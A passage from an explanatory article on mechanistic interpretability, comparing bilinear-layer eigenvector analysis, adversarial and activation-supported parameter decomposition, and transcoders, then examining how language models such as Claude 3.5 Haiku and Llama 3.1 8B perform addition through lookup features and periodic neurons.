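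The eigenvectors also revealed overfitting. In classifiers trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to build a faint pattern confined to the edge pixels, without running the model. Adding this pattern to images caused more errors than adding a shuffled version, so the classifier was relying on those pixels.

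Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public challenge to work out how a classifier labels MNIST images. The hidden rule was to answer "true" if an image resembles either a particular "1" or its photographic negative. They trained a bilinear model on the same task and found a single large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target image. The result is impressive, but the task suits the method unusually well, because squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its opposite. The method also doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which isn't bilinear.

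In a language model, the layer's inputs and outputs have no obvious meaning, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both sides of the layer and used Q to connect their features. They describe one hand-picked circuit in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. Its output feature fires on words like "not" and promotes words like "good". It depends on two kinds of input feature, one for negation and one that would otherwise promote words like "bad". Either kind alone has almost no effect, as with the product x₁x₂. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Their eigenvectors alone predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where it is active.

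Across three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough to give most output features a correlation above 0.75, again counting only inputs where the feature is active. However, the correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer, the average rose from 0.17 to 0.59 when the researchers trained the autoencoder 16 times longer, although its reconstruction error barely changed. A low correlation may therefore be due to an undertrained autoencoder rather than the layer itself.

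### What bilinear layers cost

With the same amount of training data, the children's-story model reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With the same training time, the losses were almost equal (1.337 and 1.336) because the bilinear layers ran faster. For developers with plenty of data, using bilinear layers would therefore raise the loss very little, at least at this scale of about 30 million parameters.

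Fine-tuning can also make existing models bilinear. SwiGLU uses the function z/(1 + e^(−βz)) with β = 1. As β falls to zero, the function becomes z/2, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β while fine-tuning TinyLlama on 400 million tokens. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, or 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking.

Whipp's linear surrogates fitted two of TinyLlama's layers very poorly, so products can evidently do much that a linear map cannot. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so an analysis of the converted model would describe the new layers, and the original ones may work differently.

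The method still needs a meaningful output direction t. In a deep model, this direction usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, so the analysis depends on data again. The eigenvectors of one matrix must also be perpendicular, even though the concepts a layer uses need not be. Pearce and colleagues expect this constraint to make eigenvectors harder to interpret when many of them matter.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

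Parameter decomposition doesn't require a special architecture. It splits a trained model's weight matrices into simple parts and leaves σ where it is. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used it to split up a complete, though small, language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), starts by writing each weight matrix as

W = Σ a_c b_cᵀ + Δ

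Each part a_c b_cᵀ is a matrix of rank one. It takes the dot product of the input with b_c and outputs a_c multiplied by the result. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Adding the remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the weight matrix, and training keeps Δ small.

The parts should also be used sparingly, so that only a few matter on any one input. Training works towards this in four repeated steps:

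1. A second network reads the model's activations and gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position.
2. The method multiplies each part by g + (1 − g)r, where r is any number from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 stays as it is, while a part with importance 0 can stay, shrink or disappear. Δ always has importance 0.
3. The model runs with these altered matrices, and the method computes the KL divergence from the original prediction. It does this with random values of r and with values that an optimiser has chosen to do as much damage as possible.
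4. Training adjusts the parts and the second network to reduce the damage. It also penalises high importance, with an extra penalty for parts that are important very often, since these may be doing several unrelated jobs.

Unusually, the unimportant parts must be removable in any combination. Suppose two parts add 3 and −3 to the same number. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would miss their effect. Removing either one alone changes the number by 3, which shows that both matter.

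The requirement also discourages memorisation. Suppose the model handles all days of the week with one mechanism, and a decomposition replaces it with seven copies, one for each day, of which only the current day's copy counts as important. The output is correct if the other six are removed, but the optimiser may keep all seven and remove Δ, which makes the output seven times too large. Olah's transcoder was not tested in this way when it memorised the input p.

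However, an unrestricted optimiser would make the test too strict. If 100 unused parts each add noise of 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their total is usually around 0.1. Removing only the negative ones leaves a total of about 0.5, even though none of the parts does anything useful. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts during evaluation, so it has to find systematic flaws.

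### Ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter GELU transformer they had trained on a broad collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and on average 205 had an importance above zero at a given token position.

With all the parts kept and Δ removed, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the parts with non-zero importance raised the loss to 2.94, which is about 26% higher perplexity than the original's. The original model had reached that loss after 12% of its training, so these parts leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

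The test with the worst combination went less well. After 20 steps of searching for damaging values of r, the KL divergence was 0.83, enough to lower the probability of a prediction from 100% to 44%. After 160 steps it was 25, enough to lower that probability to almost zero. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and that they don't know how much robustness a faithful explanation needs.

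The parts are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features if one ignores importances below 0.1. In one example, the model is given "< u , v" and predicts ">" with a probability of 0.55. Two parts of W_out matrices, in different layers, contribute most to this prediction. Removing one of them from the original weights lowers the probability to 0.16, removing the other lowers it to 0.24, and removing both lowers it to 0.05. A circuit of 14 parts also predicts ">" when all other parts are absent, but it fails completely when the optimiser can restore some of them.

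### Is it better than a transcoder?

At the same sparsity, replacing all four MLP layers with VPD's important parts raised the loss less than replacing them with transcoders, under each of three ways of counting active units. But the researchers had trained the transcoders to match each layer's output, while VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which the comparison also measured.

Training transcoders on the final predictions too eliminated VPD's lead. But the new transcoders that had trained on the original model's inputs to each layer failed on inputs that included the errors of earlier substitutes, and vice versa. The table shows the increase in loss, with the best result where the transcoders did well.

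| Substitute for the four MLP layers | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A faithful copy of a layer should work on both kinds of input. The transcoders trained on inputs with errors had apparently learned to compensate for those errors, which the original layers never do. This is better evidence for VPD than its lower loss in the first comparison.

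VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the transcoder's size. They also found that 57% of features from a small transcoder had several close matches in a large one, compared with only 2.7% of parts from a small VPD decomposition. The VPD figure is less convincing than it looks, because parts from different VPD runs don't match each other well anyway.

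The number of parts is reproducible, but the parts themselves are much less so. In two runs that differed only in their random start, the write direction of a part had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with its closest match in the other run, and the read direction 0.52. Ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many different decompositions may be equally faithful. If so, a researcher can't treat any one list of parts as the list of the model's mechanisms.

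### Editing a part by hand

If a part really belongs to the model, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part of a W_out matrix that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly ever on colons elsewhere. They kept its read direction b and replaced its write direction a with a new one, a′, that strongly promotes the letter "o":

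W′ = W + (a′ − a)bᵀ

The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o". The edit required no training, but it also affected some other text. The researchers compared it with small trained corrections to the same matrix. A correction trained on 10 examples did less damage than the manual edit to the text around emoticons but more to other text. One trained on 947 examples did less damage to both. The researchers picked this task because the model had parts that dealt only with emoticons, so most edits would probably be harder.

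### What happens between the two matrices

VPD splits W_in and W_out into parts separately, and the neurons lie between the two matrices. If one part of W_in adds 2 to a neuron's weighted sum and another adds −3, ReLU gives 0. Alone, the first part would give 2 and the second would give 0. The first part's effect therefore depends on whether the second is active, and a complete explanation has to cover such interactions.

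An appendix to the paper contains a first look at how common they are. It scores part B of W_in against part A by multiplying two ratios. The first measures how strongly B connects to the neurons that A connects to, and the second measures how strongly B is active at the positions where A is active. Both are relative to A's overlap with itself, so A scores 1 against itself. For example, if A connects equally to two neurons and B connects just as strongly to one of them, the first ratio is 0.5. If B is active at a tenth of A's positions, with the same strength, the second ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.05.

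Most scores in the first MLP layer were far below 1. Many of the high ones were between parts that often work together, or involved a few parts that interact with nearly everything. This is encouraging because researchers could study small groups of parts separately. Bushnaq and colleagues also give a reason to expect low scores. Interactions between unrelated mechanisms in a layer would cause errors, so training should discourage them.

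The second layer had many more interactions and the fewest parts in use (848, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers). The researchers suspect that its decomposition went wrong. The score is also crude, since it doesn't measure whether an interaction changes the model's output. For their circuits, the researchers used gradients to estimate how strongly one part influences another. They acknowledge that this describes how information flows but not the function that the neurons compute.

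### The case for staying with the original weights

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms risk being unfaithful because they are often much wider than the original layer and can represent computations that it cannot. A researcher therefore has to guess the right form for the substitute in advance. It is also unclear how to turn a finding about a substitute into a change to the model's weights. With VPD, every combination of parts is a possible setting of the original model's weights.

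The argument is strong for the parts, because they add up to the weights whatever the input. It is weaker for their importances, because a trained network predicts which parts matter and can be wrong on unfamiliar text. The published dimensions of this network imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

That is one obstacle to using the method on larger models. Each training step also includes several rounds of searching for damaging combinations, and the researchers usually have to retune several settings for each new model. Some parts also had two unrelated roles, depending on whether the input pointed along b or against it, much like the gated neurons that behave differently for positive and negative activations.

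### Using activations to find the parts

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses a method that needs less compute, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), on models with up to 8 billion parameters. ASPD replaces the large importance network with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream. Each autoencoder feature is tied to one part of the weight matrix, and that part is active exactly when the feature is. Training optimizes the active parts to reproduce the output of that one matrix, so computing the loss doesn't require running the rest of the model.

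The test covered one matrix in each of three models. A language model was given five texts, four on which one part is active and one on which a different part is active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, W_in | Gemma 2 2B, W_out | Qwen 3 8B, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 54% | 29% | 60% |
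| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

On the two larger models, VPD did barely better than guessing or no better. Cao and colleagues weighted VPD's losses the same way in all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning the weights for each model. Cao and colleagues report that automatically adjusting VPD's sparsity penalty didn't change their conclusions. Their Qwen result is for an attention matrix, so the largest model in which they tested an MLP matrix is Gemma 2 2B.

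Editing gave similar results. Cao and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the matrices' outputs. For one feature at a time, they took the parts that affected it most and subtracted them from the original weights. They measured the edit's precision by how much the chosen feature changed relative to the others, and compared it with an edit that subtracted the same number of random parts. ASPD was 3.1 times as precise as the random edit in GPT-2, 2.7 times in Gemma and 6.7 times in Qwen. VPD was about as precise as the random edit in GPT-2 and Qwen (0.9 times in both) and half as precise in Gemma.

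These tests favour parts that line up with features. ASPD achieves this partly by not requiring its parts to add up to the weight matrix and not testing whether inactive parts can be removed in every combination, the two properties that made VPD's parts pieces of the original. Cao and colleagues found that VPD's losses for these properties had mixed or negative effects on their scores. They also show that a transcoder for a single matrix is a special case of ASPD, in which the direction that switches a part on is also the direction it reads. ASPD is therefore closer to a transcoder than its name suggests, except that it replaces one matrix at a time and leaves σ unchanged.

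They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. In layer 7, one part of W_in is active in texts about NBC, ABC and Fox, and the part of W_out most strongly connected to it is active in news contexts more generally. The layer seems to turn the names of particular broadcasters into the general topic of news. In its general form, the connection score multiplies how strongly two parts are active together by how well the first part's write direction matches the second's read direction. The score has no term for the GELU between the two matrices, so it cannot show how the neurons carry out this conversion.

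## What does each method say about addition in a language model?

Researchers have studied addition in language models using transcoders, single neurons and the geometry of number representations, so it is a good case for comparing methods. Children learn to compute 36 + 59 = 95 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the same steps when asked how it got 95, but researchers who examined the internals of models found a different method.

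### A lookup table for last digits

Researchers at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the attribution graph, an approximate path runs from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. A parallel path tracks last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which promotes sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths point to 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

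The researchers call features like "6 + 9 ends in 5" lookup-table features, because together they resemble a memorised addition table. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

The same lookup feature also fires in texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year 1995. That is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

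There is a mathematical reason why a model might need such an intermediate step. A transcoder feature fires when a weighted sum s passes a threshold, and if the two numbers contribute to s separately, then

s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

We measure s from the threshold, so the feature fires when s is positive. A feature for "the sum is 5" needs both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for a single pair of digits avoids this problem, and later features can combine all the pairs with the same sum.

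### Rules and helices

In 2025, Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". In their account, small sets of neurons follow simple rules, such as firing when a number lies in a certain range, and promote answers that fit. For 36 + 59, one neuron might promote answers in the nineties and another odd answers. Many neurons together promote 95, though none of them computes the sum.

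Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a curve that goes round several circles at different speeds while moving along a straight line. They propose that the models add with the clock algorithm, combining the helices for a and b into one for a + b. The helix strongly affects addition and subtraction, and plays some role in multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

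A circle with period T places the number n at an angle of 360n/T degrees, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. The table shows this for 36 + 59, using six periods that later work found in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it implies about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
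| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 20 | 288° | 342° | 270° | 15 more than a multiple of 20 |
| 50 | 259.2° | 64.8° | 324° | 45 more than a multiple of 50 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

As in modular addition, several circles separate the correct answer from its neighbours better than one circle does. The numbers 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

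### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected these circles to specific neurons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that it represents the months on a circle of twelve, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps round that circle.

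To locate the addition, the researchers looked for subspaces of the residual stream, with at most 16 dimensions, that each hold a single quantity. They trained each subspace so that replacing its contents with those from another prompt would change the answer in the expected way. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, they could replace the starting point or the number of steps separately until just before the MLP in layer 18. After this MLP, those replacements mostly stopped working, but replacing the result now worked. Much of the combining must therefore happen in this MLP. For plain sums the evidence is less clear, because replacing one number alone worked only 62–64% of the time even before the MLP. Earlier layers may already have started to combine the two numbers.

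Replacements between tasks show that the intermediate result is an ordinary sum. When the researchers copied the subspace contents from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Across all the questions about months, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never named a month. The extra 100 makes sense because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angles.

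The method can also show where a calculation goes wrong. The model often fails on questions like "twenty months after October", but the replacement still produced the correct sum (here 30) for 63% of the questions the model got wrong. Many of the errors therefore come from converting the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model does this conversion.

They then selected the neurons whose output directions project strongly onto the subspace for the result of plain addition, with a projection more than 0.4 times as long as the direction itself. Only 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 (0.2%) qualified. The table shows the model's accuracy with only these neurons left on in that layer, and with only these set to zero. All other layers run normally.

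| Task | Original model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months, 1 to 12 steps | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 steps | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 steps | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The same neurons clearly matter for all four tasks, but they aren't the whole mechanism, because the model still does much better than guessing without them. When the researchers kept only the 28 neurons, most of the new errors on plain sums occurred when both numbers were large, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

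The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls with the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron's output direction lies mainly in the plane that represents the circle with the same period. The researchers found these planes separately, by training linear probes on plain sums to predict the sine and cosine of the answer's angle. Neurons with different periods have perpendicular output directions.

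Two of the neurons have period 2. The first is active when the model adds an even number and an odd number, and the second when it adds two even numbers. Setting both to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. For 36 + 59, this would make 94 and 96 more likely.

Steering with the probes gave weaker evidence. The researchers changed the angles in layer 18 to those of another number, and on average the model's answer changed to match. But they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the method largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". Later layers apparently also use other information about the sum.

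### How the neurons combine two numbers

Adding angles requires products, and the gated neurons in layer 18 can multiply. If one idealised neuron adds the product of the cosines and another subtracts the product of the sines, then for 36 + 59 on the circle with period 10 they give

(−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) = −0.65 − 0.35 = −1

which is the cosine of 180 degrees, the angle for sums that end in 5.

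On the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons work roughly this way, with the gate depending mainly on one number and the other weighted sum depending mainly on the other number. In neuron 8887, for example, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other weighted sum responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Six neurons share the period of 5. Each adds its output direction in proportion to its activation, and the total, rather than any single neuron's output, points roughly towards the right place on the circle.

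On plain sums, both numbers affect both weighted sums in all 28 neurons. Products can still arise, since (p + q)² contains 2pq, but the exact formula for these mixed neurons is unknown. So it is too early to say that the model uses the clock algorithm for 36 + 59, even though the circles are present.

### Looking for the same neurons in other ways

Shilov and colleagues checked their gradient-based scores against these neurons. Among the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18, they found 17 of the 28 for plain sums and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to weekdays. A random selection of 40 would usually contain none. One method identifies neurons by where they write and the other estimates how much they affect the prediction, so this overlap is good evidence that the neurons matter. But the gradient scores missed 11 of the neurons for plain sums, which shows that a first-order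 estimate can overlook parts of a known mechanism.

Their search for groups of neurons, which did not start from any task, also found a group of eight neurons for addition in layers 18 and 19. In one example, the model correctly continues "43 active cases (40 at the border and" with "three", but without the eight neurons it predicts "four". This group is consistent with the figure of 28, because a group only has to preserve the predictions on which it passes the tests, while the 28 had to handle 10,000 different sums. Shilov and colleagues also credit Arora and colleagues with finding groups of neurons for intermediate steps in addition.

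Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the mechanism in three transcoders for layer 18. They picked features by the same rule used to select the 28 neurons and found between 48 and 87 per transcoder, with the same periods as the neurons. Most were close copies of the neurons. In the transcoder with 87 features, 63 had output directions very similar to a neuron's, and the other 24 matched less well.

Subtracting the contributions of all 87 features from the original layer's output lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%, almost as much as removing the 28 neurons, which lowered it to 23.6% in this experiment. Subtracting only the 63 close copies lowered it to 75.2%. Subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. That is hard to reconcile with the further drop from 75.2% to 30.6% when they are subtracted along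 with the close copies. The two groups may be partly redundant, so that the model can still do most sums after losing either one but not after losing both.

### One mechanism or several?

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the information that the helix holds in periods 2, 5 and 10, and the approximate path carries roughly what the helix's long periods and straight part provide. Examined by itself, a neuron with period 2 promotes even answers, which would count as one of Nikankin's heuristics. Neuron 8887 looks like an entry in a lookup table for adding a number that ends in 1 or 6 to one that ends in 0 or 5.

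Storing an answer for each pair of digits still differs from adding angles. A table for last digits needs an entry for every pair, or 55 if order doesn't matter, whereas a circle needs only two dimensions. The argument that a model must first detect pairs applies to units that add their inputs before a threshold, but not to gated neurons, which can multiply. The lookup table in Claude 3.5 Haiku could therefore reflect the model's own neurons, or be partly a product of the transcoder, whose features cannot multiply and whose sparsity penalty favours one specific feature over several general ones.

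The addition features in the Llama transcoders have periodic patterns like the neurons', which suggests that a transcoder doesn't always turn addition into a table of digit pairs. This evidence is inconclusive because Shabalin and Piotrowski selected features that write to the same subspace as the periodic neurons, so they were likely to find periodic ones. They also studied a different model and used single-layer transcoders instead of a cross-layer one.

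The circles may not be a complete description either. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for answers that begin with particular digits, such as 9, and these are difficult to express as waves. The evidence for the 28 neurons comes from one model and from questions that only involve counting forwards. Llama probably adds with a few periodic neurons, which different methods describe at different levels, and other models may divide the computation differently.

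### What a linear surrogate would miss

A linear map can't add angles on any of the six circles if the two numbers contribute separately to its input. If both numbers run from 1 to 100, each circle's period fits into that range a whole number of times, so the best linear prediction for all six circles is zero. A linear surrogate would then lose the part of the output that encodes the sum.

The real layer may be less extreme. The probes start to detect the circles for the sum around layer 15, so part of the answer may already be in the MLP's input, where a linear map could copy it. Feucht and colleagues did not fit a linear surrogate to the layer. Replacing the layer with one would test this directly, by showing whether accuracy on sums stays well above the 24% that remains without the 28 neurons. The surrogate's R² on ordinary text would be a poor predictor of that accuracy, because the 28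 neurons matter mainly for numbers and contribute little to the variance on ordinary text.

A linear map for a single input again leaves out why a gate is open. Freezing the gate of neuron 8887 makes the neuron's output for "six hours after 15:00" depend only on the six. The Jacobian includes the effects of both numbers, but it may be inaccurate for a change of even one hour, because going from 15:00 to 16:00 moves the hour by a fifth of a turn on the circle with period 5 and by half a turn on the circle with period 2.
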